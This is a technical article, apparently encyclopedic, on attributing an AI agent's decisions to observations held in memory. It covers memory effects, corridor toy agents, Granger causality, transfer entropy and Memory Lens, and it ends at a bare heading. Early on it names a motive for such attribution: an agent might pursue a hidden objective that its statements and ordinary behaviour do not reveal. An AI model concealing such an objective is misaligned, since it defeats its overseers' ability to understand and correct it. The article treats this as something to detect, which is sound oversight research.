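# Attributing an agent's decisions to information held in memory from earlier observations

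## What it means for a decision to depend on a remembered observation

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives an observation from its environment and takes an action. Examples include robots with cameras, game-playing programs, and language models that operate a computer. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the agent has received so far into a probability for each possible action. When an agent has memory, its action can depend on something it observed thousands of steps earlier. A log of its behaviour lists observations and actions in order but does not show which observation led to which action.

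Attribution is the attempt to score how much each past input contributed to one decision. Engineers want such scores for debugging, and also because an agent might have a hidden objective, an aim that guides its decisions over time but that neither its statements nor its ordinary behaviour reveals. Attributing behaviour to training data, the examples from which a network learned its weights, is a different question with its own methods.

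### Partial observability and the forms of memory

Agents need memory because they rarely see everything that matters. At time t the environment is in some state s_t, but the agent receives only an observation o_t, which can leave out most of that state. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, give the example of a screenshot, which shows the application in the foreground, while the computer's state includes every running process. Under this condition, called partial observability, the best action generally depends on the history of observations, not just the latest one. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that in physical control, where sensors are noisy and delayed, a policy that uses only the current observation is generally suboptimal.

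*MemJev* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, a shell game in which a robot must fetch a cube from under one of several identical cups after someone has shuffled them. The last camera image shows a row of identical cups, so the information about which one to lift must come from earlier observations.

Memory comes in three main forms. Recurrent memory is an internal state h_t of fixed size, which the network updates at each step from its previous value and the new observation:

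h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)

The policy then picks an action from h_t, so anything the agent retains about the past has to be in that state. Context memory is the history itself, which a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, rereads at every step as a sequence of earlier observations and actions. Stored memory consists of notes or records outside the model, which a retrieval procedure later brings back into the context. *ECoMEM* (2026), a paper on robot control, lists long contexts, recurrent states and retrieval banks, along with a rarer method that writes history into the network's weights while the agent runs.

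The forms of memory differ in how easily an investigator can isolate one old observation. In a study of small robot policies, *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard recurrent network carried 128 bytes forward regardless of episode length, while a transformer's history grew from 8.2 kilobytes at 33 steps to 262 kilobytes at 1,024. Each old observation keeps its own place in the transformer's larger history, where an investigator can edit it. A recurrent state blends old observations together, so no particular number in h_t belongs to o_k, and removing o_k means going back to step k and rerunning all the later updates. Many systems mix the forms. MemJev, for instance, keeps a recurrent state beside a short window of recent frames, so a frame that has left the window can affect a decision only through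 the state.

### Decodable, predictive, used

Here, an agent's decision relies on a past observation if the agent would have acted differently had the observation been different. People confuse this with two other claims, that the observation can be decoded from the agent's memory and that it helps to predict the agent's action. Neither of these establishes reliance.

The usual tool for decoding is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's internal state. A probe can succeed even when the network doesn't use that fact, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simple example. A network takes three integers i, j and k, and its hidden layer computes i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is i + j + k. A probe on the first hidden number recovers i + j perfectly, but overwriting that number would not change the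 output.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both this pattern and its opposite in image networks trained to count objects. In the final layer, a probe can accurately read the count from the internal vectors that correspond to the objects in the picture, but swapping those vectors for others no longer affects the network's answer. In the middle layers, swapping them changes the answer, even though probes recover little about the count. Probe accuracy alone therefore doesn't establish whether a decision depended on an observation.

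An agent's memory can hold the same kind of surplus information. In one task that Li, Xu and colleagues used, the agent sees a string of bits, waits, and is then asked for one of them. Once the question appears, the agent needs only that bit to answer correctly. But agents that had learned the task with two-bit and three-bit strings still held 1.91 and 2.69 bits on average at that point, so a probe applied then would find bits that the answer does not need.

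An agent may also need to remember information that doesn't affect its current decision. In another of their tasks, a robot sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, and then waits. It waits in the same way whatever it saw, so its action at that point depends on neither fact, but its memory must keep both for later. Reliance therefore connects a particular observation with a particular decision, and asking whether an agent uses its memory is too coarse. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* shows how much the timing of the decision matters in robot air hockey.

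In this 2026 paper, the policy cannot observe the puck for up to half a second at a time. Erasing the policy's recurrent state at the start of a 400-millisecond blackout sharply reduced performance, but erasing it while the puck was in view had no effect.

Using prediction to test for memory can also mislead in other ways. *Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016) measures how much an agent's earlier observations reveal about its action once the current observation is known. It argues that if they reveal anything more, every possible implementation of that agent must have some memory. This holds if the log contains everything the agent can currently see. Otherwise, an old observation may predict the action only because what was observed then affected something the agent can see now but the log omits. An agent may also use a remembered observation that doesn't help predict its action,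 as the corridor example below shows.

### The memory effect

Reliance needs a definition that yields a number. Take the real history up to a decision at time t. Replace one past observation o_k with some other observation o'_k, and replay every later observation and action exactly as the log has them. The memory effect is the distance between the policy's action probabilities under the two histories:

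M_k = D( π(· | o_1, a_1, …, o_k, …, o_t), π(· | o_1, a_1, …, o'_k, …, o_t) )

Here π(· | history) is the list of action probabilities that the policy assigns after that history. A convenient choice for D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. D is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when no action has a nonzero probability in both. If the replacement lowers an agent's chance of turning left from 90% to 60%, the memory effect is 0.3.

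With context memory, the investigator edits one entry and runs the network once more. With recurrent memory, the investigator returns to h_{k-1}, feeds in o'_k, and then feeds in the recorded observations from step k+1 onwards. With stored memory, any notes the agent wrote after step k count as memory and not as recorded actions, so the agent has to write them again from the altered history.

The idea comes from the study of cause and effect, where *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines a controlled direct effect as the change in one variable when another changes and all the rest stay fixed. For the memory effect, the later observations and actions stay fixed. The memory can still change, because the test is whether the earlier observation affects the decision through it.

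A memory effect is specific to one history and one replacement, so finding zero for one replacement does not rule out a nonzero effect for another. The replay can also produce a history that could never occur, such as a "right" cue followed by a walk that only a "left" cue would have prompted. A neural network's response to such a history may reveal little about how it normally operates.

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, avoid impossible histories by building two complete, valid histories that end with the same current inputs. A robot takes a block from one of two trays and must later return it to that tray. By then both trays are empty, and the image, the robot's joint positions and the instruction are the same whichever tray the block came from. The test runs the same frozen policy with each memory, using the same random seed, and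 compares the actions.

All 64 pairs of histories in this task produced different actions, but the robot chose the correct tray for both pasts under every seed in only 20 pairs. In a second task, which involves swapping blocks, all 24 pairs produced different actions but none produced a different choice of tray, so the memory changed the arm's path without changing the decision. A memory effect above zero therefore means little unless one knows which actions were compared. For a question about decisions, D should compare the probabilities of trays, not of motor commands.

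### The total effect

The past also affects an agent's decisions through the world, because the agent's earlier moves change its surroundings or its position and it later sees the result. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, give the example of a reader who folds the corner of a page so they don't need to remember its number. In their experiments, simple learning agents searched a grid for a goal. An agent with 16 weights per action collected more reward than one with 64 when only the smaller agent could see the shortest path marked on the ground.

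Robots can learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. Li, Xu and colleagues found a policy that stored an object's destination in the robot's posture. As the robot carried the object, the gap between its hand positions for different destinations grew from 0.04 to 2.07 centimetres. Someone who searched only the network's memory would have missed this information. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats agent and environment as one system with a joint state (s_t, h_t), which is useful here because a trace of the past can be stored in either part.

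The total effect includes both routes. To measure it, the experimenter replaces o_k with o'_k when the agent receives it, lets the agent and environment run freely from there, and compares the two runs' action probabilities at the later decision. This is an intervention, meaning the experimenter sets a variable to a chosen value instead of recording the value it happened to take. It changes what the agent sees but not the state of the world at that moment. Both runs should use the same random draws, so that a later coin toss lands the same way in each.

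Subtracting the effect through memory from an observation's total effect may not give the effect through the world. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar problem for the effect of changing an action rather than an observation. In one simulated case of sepsis, a clinician and an AI system treat a patient and the treatment fails. Had the clinician overridden the AI at step 10, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. The analysis attributes 45.6% of this effect to how the clinician and AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. Measuring each route separately from the original course of events and adding the two does not generally give the total effect, so the paper's formula measures one route backwards, starting from the altered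 course of events.

### The corridor example

A toy problem with known answers lets us check attribution methods. The one here is a variant of the T-Maze, a classic memory test that *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) traces to Bakker in 2001. A fair coin picks left or right, and at step 1 the agent sees a cue showing the result. It walks down a corridor from step 2 to step 9, then reaches a junction at step 10 and turns left or right. Each observation has three parts: the cue, which is blank when there is nothing to show; the agent's position across the corridor (left wall, middle or right wall); and whether it has reached the junction.

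In the plain version, the agent writes the cue into memory at step 1, copies it forward unchanged, walks down the middle and turns to the side the cue indicated. The turn relies on o_1. Reversing the cue reverses the turn, so the memory effect and the total effect are both 1.

The wall-hugging agent has no memory. When it sees the cue, it steps to the wall on that side, then walks straight down the corridor and, at the junction, turns towards whichever wall is beside it. The cue predicts the turn perfectly, but the agent chooses the turn using only its present position. Suppose the cue was "left". If we change it to "right" in the log and replay the rest, the agent is still at the left wall at step 10 and still turns left, so the memory effect is 0. If the agent instead sees "right" at step 1 and then runs freely, it walks along the right wall and turns right, so the total effect is 1.

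The matching agent sees a second cue at step 5, set by a second fair coin. It turns left if the cues match and right if they differ. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) describes a similar task, Minigrid-Memory, in which the agent sees an object at the start and must later turn towards the identical one. In the corridor, knowing only one of the two cues doesn't help someone predict the turn, but knowing both lets them predict it with certainty. Information that several inputs give only jointly is called synergy. Reversing either cue alone reverses the turn, so the turn depends on both. The total effect of the first cue is 1 only because both runs use the same toss of the second coin. If that coin were tossed afresh in each run, the agent would turn left half the time whatever the first cue was, and comparing averages would show no effect.

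The last agent sees the same cue twice, at steps 1 and 5. This makes the information redundant, meaning it is available from more than one input. The agent counts each "left" as +1, each "right" as −1 and a blank as 0, and keeps a running sum. It turns left if the sum is positive, right if it is negative, and at random if it is zero. The turn depends on both showings, though either alone would be enough. Blanking one leaves the sum at +1 or −1 and does not change the turn. Reversing one brings the sum to zero, so the agent turns at random, an effect of 0.5. Reversing both has an effect of 1. Whether the first cue appears to matter therefore depends on what replaces it. An agent that stored the first showing and ignored the second would produce the same log.

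| Version | Past observations the turn relies on | Does the first cue alone predict the turn? | Memory effect of reversing the first cue | Total effect of reversing the first cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered cue | The cue | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Wall-hugging | None | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Matching cues | Both cues, jointly | No | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated cue | Both showings, either one sufficient | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

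The memory effect can exceed the total effect. For example, a wall-hugging agent might also remember the cue, and turn left when the cue agrees with its wall and right when it doesn't. Reversing the cue in the log makes it disagree with the wall and flips the turn, so the memory effect is 1. Reversing the cue in a free run also changes which wall the agent hugs, so the two still agree, the agent still turns left, and the total effect is 0.

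### What each kind of evidence requires

Some methods need only records of behaviour, so they can be used when a system's owner shares only logs. Granger causality tests whether past observations and actions together predict the agent's actions better than its past actions alone, and transfer entropy measures that kind of improvement in bits.

Integrated gradients differentiates the policy's output with respect to each past input, so the investigator needs access to the network's weights.

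Experiments require running the agent again. Measuring the memory effect takes only a saved history and a policy that accepts an edited version of it. Measuring the total effect also requires the environment, or a faithful simulator of it, to restart from step k with the same random draws. This is easy in a simulated corridor but usually not possible when the agent has already sent emails or moved real objects.

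## Granger causality: whether past observations help predict actions

Granger causality is a statistical test of whether past values of one series of measurements improve predictions of another. Economists developed it for data such as prices and output, where they could rarely run experiments, and neuroscientists later applied it to recordings of brain activity.

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, credits the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The definition relies on the assumption that the future cannot cause the past. Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous time step, and let σ²(X | U) be the variance of the errors that remain when someone predicts X from U as well as possible. Then Y causes X if leaving Y out makes the predictions worse:

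σ²(X | U) < σ²(X | U − Y)

Recording everything in the universe is impossible, so Granger replaced U with a chosen set of series. The test's result then depends on which series are chosen, and a common cause missing from the set can make Y appear to cause X. *Granger Causality* (Shojaie and Fox, 2021) describes a 1982 commentary that used the test to conclude that US gross national product causes sunspots. A rebuttal the next year suggested that a different model would have led to a different conclusion.

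### Comparing two models of the action

Suppose the action is a number, such as a steering angle. The investigator starts with a reduced model, which predicts each action from the agent's previous d actions:

a_t = c + α_1 a_{t−1} + … + α_d a_{t−d} + e_t

A full model then adds the previous d observations:

a_t = c′ + α′_1 a_{t−1} + … + α′_d a_{t−d} + β_1 o_{t−1} + … + β_d o_{t−d} + e′_t

If every β is zero, past observations add nothing. In practice the fitted values are never exactly zero, because extra terms always fit some of the noise. The F-test therefore checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce:

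F = [(RSS_red − RSS_full) / (r − s)] / [RSS_full / (T − r)]

RSS is a model's sum of squared errors, r and s are the numbers of coefficients in the full and reduced models, and T is the number of actions predicted.

Suppose the remembered-cue agent runs the corridor 100 times, 50 with each cue, and turns the wrong way five times for each cue. Left is coded as +1 and right as −1. The agent's earlier actions are always the same, so the reduced model can only predict the average turn, 0, and its squared errors sum to 100. The full model predicts 0.8 times the cue, and its squared errors sum to 36. With r = 2 and s = 1, F is (64 / 1) / (36 / 98), or about 174. If the cue were irrelevant, F would exceed 3.9 only about one time in 20.

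Most agents choose from a list of actions, and linear formulas are poorly suited to predicting such choices. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, argued that definitions based on linear prediction are inadequate for discrete data and replaced them with conditional independence. Under this definition, past observations do not Granger-cause the action if the next action is independent of those observations, given the agent's past actions. Kim, Putrino and colleagues (2011), in *A Granger Causality Measure for Point Process Models*, similarly adapted the test because a neuron's firing is a series of discrete events.

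With discrete actions, each model assigns a probability to every action the agent took. Write ℓ for the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. The likelihood-ratio statistic is:

G = 2(ℓ_full − ℓ_red)

If past observations add nothing, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − s degrees of freedom. For the original remembered-cue agent, which never makes a mistake, the reduced model gives each turn a probability of 1/2 and the full model gives it a probability of 1. Over 100 episodes, G is 200 × ln 2, or about 139, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84. The F-test can't be used here because its formula divides by RSS_full, which is zero.

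### Results for the corridor agents

The wall-hugging agent has no memory, but it turns the same way as the remembered-cue agent after every cue. The contents of the reduced model determine whether the test separates the two agents. The table gives the share of turns that the best possible model predicts correctly, before and after the investigator adds the cue to the model.

| Already in the reduced model | Remembered-cue agent | Wall-hugging agent |
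|---|---|---|
| Actions from steps 2 to 9 | 50% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| Actions from steps 1 to 9 | 50% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Actions from steps 2 to 9, and the current observation | 50% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The two agents look identical when compared only on their actions from steps 2 to 9, which are all "walk forward". An investigator using only those actions would wrongly conclude that the wall-hugging agent remembers the cue. Adding the current observation corrects this mistake because it includes the wall beside the agent. Granger's basic test uses only earlier values, but an agent's action responds to what it sees at the same step, so the models with and without past observations should both include the current observation.

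Adding the action from step 1 to the predictors has the same effect, because the wall-hugging agent moved towards the wall then, and that move reveals the cue. This result also shows that the test does not measure the total effect, which is 1 for the wall-hugging agent. The test removes any influence that travels through the agent's earlier moves when those moves are among the predictors.

The investigator must also choose the number of past steps, d, carefully. Shojaie and Fox warn that a model with too few steps misses long-range connections, while one with too many can overfit, or fit accidents of the data. In the corridor the cue comes nine steps before the turn, so a model with d = 8 leaves it out. For an agent that acts on something it saw thousands of steps ago, the model would need thousands of coefficients. An easier approach is to treat each episode as one data point and use a few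 early observations as predictors, but the investigator must then guess which ones to include.

Either way, the result describes a collection of episodes. If an agent consults its memory in half of them and ignores it in the rest, the test can detect that the cue matters on average, but it cannot score an individual turn.

The repeated-cue agent poses a different problem. If both models already contain the cue from step 5, adding the cue from step 1 improves nothing, and vice versa. Only a test that adds both cues together finds an improvement, from 50% to 100%. Granger described a similar case, in which two series carry equal information about a third and neither counts as a cause, although their sum would. That conclusion holds only if the two series are exact copies, but Granger's contain independent noise, so using both averages some of it away, and dropping either one makes the predictions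 slightly worse. The test can also fail on real circuits. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses work by Kispersky and colleagues in which Granger analysis failed because of the same mechanisms that keep a neural circuit working when its properties change.

### Nonlinear dependence and neural versions

The matching agent's turn depends on whether its two cues agree. If left is coded as +1 and right as −1, the turn is the product of the two cues, so it averages 0 given either cue alone. A linear model that includes both cues therefore has coefficients near zero for both and shows no dependence.

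A model that allows products of the cues predicts the turn perfectly. If the reduced model contains the second cue, adding the first raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. Both the products and the second cue are necessary, since the first cue alone does not improve predictions even in a perfectly flexible model. Linear tests can also fail when the nonlinearity is mild, as in a 1992 example by Baek and Brock cited in *Economy Statistical Recurrent Units for Inferring Nonlinear Granger Causality* (Khanna and Tan, 2019).

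Neural networks can learn such combinations without anyone specifying them in advance. Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, define series j as irrelevant to a target if the function that predicts the target gives the same output whatever the past of series j. They train a separate network g for each target by minimising:

Σ_t (x_t − g(past of all series))² + λ Σ_j ‖W_j‖

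Here x_t is the target, W_j is the group of weights through which series j enters the network, and ‖W_j‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The second term adds a penalty for every series the network uses. After each training step, the procedure reduces each ‖W_j‖ by a fixed amount, or sets the whole group to zero if ‖W_j‖ is already smaller than that amount. A series keeps nonzero weights only if it reduces the prediction error enough to offset its penalty. If all the weights in a group are zero, the network cannot be using that series, but nonzero weights don't guarantee that it is, because they can cancel one another out.

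Tank and colleagues use a separate network for each target because, when targets share a hidden layer, it is hard to exclude a series from the prediction of one target while keeping it for another. This matters less when there is only one action to predict. Their method can also select how far back each series matters by penalising older inputs more heavily. It keeps every lag up to some cut-off, so in the corridor it could show that cues matter up to nine steps back, but not that only the cue from exactly nine steps back matters.

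Tank and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from the Lorenz-96 equations, a nonlinear model of climate dynamics in which each variable depends on a few neighbours. They scored the results by the chance that a real connection ranks above a false one, where guessing gives 50%. With 500 time steps of moderately chaotic data, a feedforward network scored 95.7% and a recurrent one 76.1%. Doubling the data raised these scores to 99.1% and 90.0%. With 1,000 steps of more chaotic data, the recurrent network scored 96.25% and the feedforward one 92.0%. These are good scores, but the simulated data included every variable and came from fixed equations, which is seldom true of data from an agent at work.

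For longer delays, Khanna and Tan use a recurrent network that keeps running averages of its inputs over several time scales. Some averages follow recent inputs and others change slowly, so the network can combine them to pick out older parts of the record. They still train one network per target.

Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, train one network to predict all the series jointly, with no penalty for using inputs. To test whether one series helps predict another, they blank the first series' past and measure how much the prediction error on the second grows. They repeat this comparison many times, each time switching off a random set of hidden units, the same set with and without the blanking, and count how often blanking makes the prediction worse. On small simulated systems of three series, the method scored 1.00 when one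 series drove two others and when two drove one. It scored 0.88 on a chain, with a standard deviation of 0.18 over only three datasets.

Blanking an input is quicker than training a new reduced model, which would help an investigator with a thousand past observations to check, but the two methods can give different answers. Suppose the joint network predicts the repeated-cue agent's turn using only the first showing of the cue. Blanking that showing ruins the prediction, whereas a newly trained reduced model would learn to use the second. Sultan and Ombao partly address this by also training versions of the network with randomly missing inputs.

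The investigator trains all these networks on the agent's log to model its behaviour. Their weights and errors show how someone could predict the agent's actions. The agent's own network may compute those actions differently, and the procedure does not examine that network.

### When other variables already fix the action

Another corridor agent also steps to the wall on the side of the cue, as the wall-hugging agent does, but it chooses its turn from a memory of the cue, so its memory effect is 1. Its log is identical to the wall-hugging agent's, and its position at the junction already predicts every turn. Adding the cue cannot improve the prediction, so the test does not detect the memory effect.

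Granger recognised the general problem and excluded series that their own past predicts exactly. If X_t = bt and Y_t = c(t + 1), then adding b to the last value of X predicts X perfectly, and so does multiplying the last value of Y by b/c. Granger saw no way to decide whether Y causes X in this case. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, a 2022 review, lists deterministic dynamics among four main ways the test fails, and adds that the signal can be very weak when a system has little randomness.

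The test can work on a deterministic policy. The plain remembered-cue agent is deterministic, but a random coin flip sets its cue, and nothing else in the log reveals the result. The test fails when the other predictors leave no uncertainty about the action. Omitting the current position from the models makes the wall-hugging agent appear to remember, but including it hides the memory of the agent that does remember.

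Mistakes can help distinguish the two agents. Suppose each agent's first step takes it to the wrong wall in 10 of 100 episodes, five at each wall. The wall-hugging agent then turns towards that wall, while the remembering agent still follows the cue. Position alone predicts 90% of the remembering agent's turns, and adding the cue raises this to 100%, which gives a G of about 65. For the wall-hugging agent, the cue still adds nothing. If the log contained only one such mistake, the conclusion would depend on that single episode. Agents that always take their most probable action make fewer of these mistakes than agents that sample actions in proportion to their probabilities.

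### A test on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists rarely have a known answer against which to check a method, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience tools to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. Other researchers had already photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 switching transistors, which allowed a simulator to reproduce the state of each one. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip.

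For the Granger analysis, they imitated recordings of brain regions by averaging the switching of nearby transistors and smoothing the result over time. This gave one signal for each of five parts of the chip: two parts of the decoder, which interprets instructions; the status bits; the registers, which hold numbers; and the accumulator, which holds results of arithmetic. They cut each game's signals into 100 trials of one millisecond and fitted models with up to 31 past steps. They chose 20 steps using a standard criterion that balances fit against complexity. The models for each pair of regions also included the other regions' signals.

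The analysis correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. However, it also found communication between the two parts of the decoder during Donkey Kong, although they work independently. During Pitfall, it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording concluded that the method gave some high-level insight but little understanding of how the processor works.

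The study does not identify which assumption caused each error. The processor is deterministic and highly nonlinear, and averaging over a region discards the individual signals that carry the computation. An agent's log can be better data, since it may record the exact observations and actions. But the chip analysis had signals from inside the machine and as much data as the simulator could produce, which an investigator with a log lacks. *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate* (2026) similarly tested Granger scores on simulated brain regions with known connections. It found that the relation between the scores and the simulation's actual parameters often did not hold, and that nonlinearity altered it.

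### The dispute over estimation and meaning

In the same year as the microprocessor study, Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon published a critique of Granger causality in neuroscience that started a dispute. Stokes had already made the case in a 2015 doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*. The critique concerned the statistician John Geweke's form of the measure, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' error variances and can be split by frequency. Stokes found that fitting the full and reduced models separately gives scores that have large biases or uncertainties and are sometimes negative. A true score cannot be negative, because extra information never makes the best possible prediction worse.

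The trouble comes from the reduced model, which predicts a series from its own past alone. Even when a few past steps of all the series are enough to predict the next step, a single series generally needs infinitely many. With few steps, the reduced model fits poorly, and the other series look more useful than they are. For example, a reduced model of the wall-hugging agent that omits its action at step 1 credits the cue with information that the agent's past actions already contain. With many steps, the estimates become noisy.

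Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017) replied in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience* that methods for avoiding this already existed. One is to fit only the full model and calculate the reduced model's error from it. They applied this method to the critics' example of three connected series, simulating it 10,000 times with 500 observations each. No score was negative, and bias and variance were much smaller than with separate fits, though the difference shrank for very long series. Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2017) also repeated the critics' simulations, and reported in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality* that updated methods reduced or removed the problems.

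In *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, Stokes and Purdon (2017) agreed that fitting a single model solves the estimation problem, but said many analysts still fit two, probably unaware of the risk. Both sides now agree on the calculation for linear models. Barnett and colleagues list nonlinearity, outside influences, measurement noise and relations that change over time as remaining challenges, all of which can occur in an agent's log.

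Barnett, Barrett and Seth still disagree with Stokes and Purdon about what the Granger score means. In *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience* (2018), Barnett, Barrett and Seth argue that it measures information flow between series and was never meant to describe the mechanism that produces them, noting that it is equivalent to transfer entropy for Gaussian variables. Stokes and Purdon accept this distinction in principle but expect investigators to read the score as a claim about mechanism. Their warning applies directly to agents, because whether an agent relies on a memory is a question about mechanism.

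Their main example is that the score ignores the dynamics of the series that receives the influence. A simple agent shows why this matters for memory. Suppose it adjusts a motor's speed by the rule:

a_t = ρ a_{t−1} + β o_{t−1} + e_t

Its observations are independent random numbers with variance σ_o², and the noise e_t has variance σ_e². The full model's error variance is σ_e². The reduced model cannot predict the observation term, so its error variance is β²σ_o² + σ_e². Geweke's score is therefore:

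ln(1 + β²σ_o² / σ_e²)

The score does not depend on ρ, which sets how much of the last action carries over into the next. Each observation affects only one action in an agent with ρ = 0, while more than a third of its effect remains 100 steps later in an agent with ρ = 0.99. Both agents get the same score because the test attributes any effect that persists to the agent's own past actions.

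## Transfer entropy: measuring in bits what actions owe to the past

Transfer entropy makes the same comparison as Granger causality, but in bits. It measures how much an agent's past observations reduce uncertainty about its next action when its past actions are already known. It assumes no particular formula linking observations to actions, so it covers the nonlinear rules that linear Granger tests miss.

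### From entropy to transfer entropy

The entropy of an action measures how uncertain it is:

H(a) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The sum runs over the possible actions. A turn decided by a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain turn has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy, H(a | c), is the average uncertainty about a for someone who knows c. Conditional mutual information, I(a; b | c) = H(a | c) − H(a | b, c), is how much learning b further reduces that uncertainty on average.

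Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, defined the transfer entropy from one series to another as the information that the first series' past gives about the second's next value, for someone who knows the second's own past. From an agent's observations to its actions, this is:

T = H(a_t | past actions) − H(a_t | past actions, past observations)

Transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information, not an entropy, as *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) points out.

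One of Schreiber's simulations shows why the definition includes the second series' own past. In a row of 100 sites, each site influenced only the next one. At one strength of influence, the sites settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Each site's state could be predicted from its neighbour's, so the ordinary mutual information between them was 1 bit, although no new information was passing along the row. Transfer entropy was zero, because each site's own past already predicted its next state. Including the past can also hide an agent's reliance on what it observes. If an agent follows road signs that alternate between left and right, its past turns predict the next one, so transfer entropy is zero even though the agent obeys every sign.

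Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that the two measures are equivalent when the variables have a joint Gaussian distribution. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is a constant plus half the logarithm of its variance. Transfer entropy is the difference between two conditional entropies, so the constants cancel, leaving half the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' error variances. Geweke's Granger score is the whole logarithm, so it is twice the transfer entropy when both use natural logarithms. Transfer entropy therefore ignores how long an effect persists in the agent's own actions, just as the Granger score does in the motor-speed example.

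Discrete actions have a similar correspondence. If both models in the likelihood-ratio test can assign any probabilities to the actions after each history, then G = 2N ln 2 × T, where N is the number of decisions and T is the transfer entropy calculated from the log. For the remembered-cue agent, T is 1 bit, so 100 episodes give the G of 139 found earlier. Another 100 episodes would double G but leave T the same, because G measures the strength of the evidence and T measures the size of the dependence.

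If the agent turns the wrong way in 10% of episodes, someone who knows the cue still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the turn, so T falls to 0.53 bits. T falls faster than accuracy does, and is only 0.19 bits for an agent that follows the cue 75% of the time.

T is an average over many decisions. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) derives a version for single moments, which for an agent is:

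log₂ [ p(a_t | past actions, past observations) / p(a_t | past actions) ]

For the agent with 10% errors, each correct turn scores 0.85 bits and each wrong turn scores −2.32 bits, for an average of 0.53. A negative score means the agent's turn was less likely given the cue than without it. Unlike the Granger test, this method scores each turn separately. But the probabilities come from all the episodes together, so the agent could have ignored the cue once, turned the right way by luck, and still scored 0.85 for that turn.

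### Memory Lens: a lower bound on an agent's memory

Dann and colleagues applied this kind of measurement to artificial agents in 2016. Their method, Memory Lens, works backwards from a decision and asks how much each earlier step adds. Write Z_k for everything the log holds about step k: the observation, the action and the reward, which is the number that tells a learning agent how well it is doing. The information credited to the step i steps before the decision is:

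M_i = I(a_t; Z_{t−i} | o_t, Z_{t−i+1}, …, Z_{t−1})

M_0 is the information that the current observation alone gives about the action. All the later terms are conditioned on the current observation, so the wall-hugging agent correctly scores zero on them.

The sum of the terms from M_1 onwards is the total information that the past gives about the action beyond the current observation. Dann and colleagues proved that this sum can't exceed log₂ C, where C is the smallest number of memory states that could reproduce the agent's behaviour. The past can affect the action only through the current observation and the agent's memory state, so once the observation is known, the past can give no more information about the action than the memory state does. A variable with C possible values carries at most log₂ C bits. The bound holds however the agent works internally, so an investigator with only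 a log of the agent's behaviour can work out the minimum memory the agent must have.

That minimum can be far below the memory a task requires. In the recall task of Li, Xu and colleagues, an agent needs eight memory states to hold a three-bit string until the question comes, but its answer is a single bit, so the sum is at most 1 bit. Averaging over many steps lowers the figure further. The remembered-cue agent uses its memory in only one of ten steps, so the average over all steps is 0.1 bits. Dann and colleagues therefore proved that the bound also holds for a chosen set of situations, such as arrivals at the junction, where the figure is 1 bit.

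They tested the method on deep Q-networks, a type of game-playing network, which they trained on 49 Atari games for 50 million steps per game. Each network received the latest four frames, so only M_1, M_2 and M_3 could reflect real use of the past. They recorded each network playing 10,000 games and found that the amount of information from earlier frames differed sharply across the 49 Atari games.

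Estimates from a limited log are rarely exactly zero, so Dann and colleagues compared each one with chance. They replaced every recorded action with a random draw from the agent's overall mix of actions, recalculated M_i, and repeated this 100 times. They counted an estimate as significant if it reached the 95th-smallest of the 100 simulated values. The test is probably stricter than necessary, because the random draws also remove the action's dependence on the current screen, which leaves more randomness for an old frame to match by accident. A more exact test would swap old frames only between moments with identical newer histories, but few logs contain enough such moments.

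The Atari study shows that the calculation is feasible, but not that it is accurate. Dann and colleagues had the networks and could have altered an old frame to see whether the action changed, but they left such experiments to future work. The study's four-frame window also provides little evidence about memories that last for thousands of steps.

### Later uses of the same quantity

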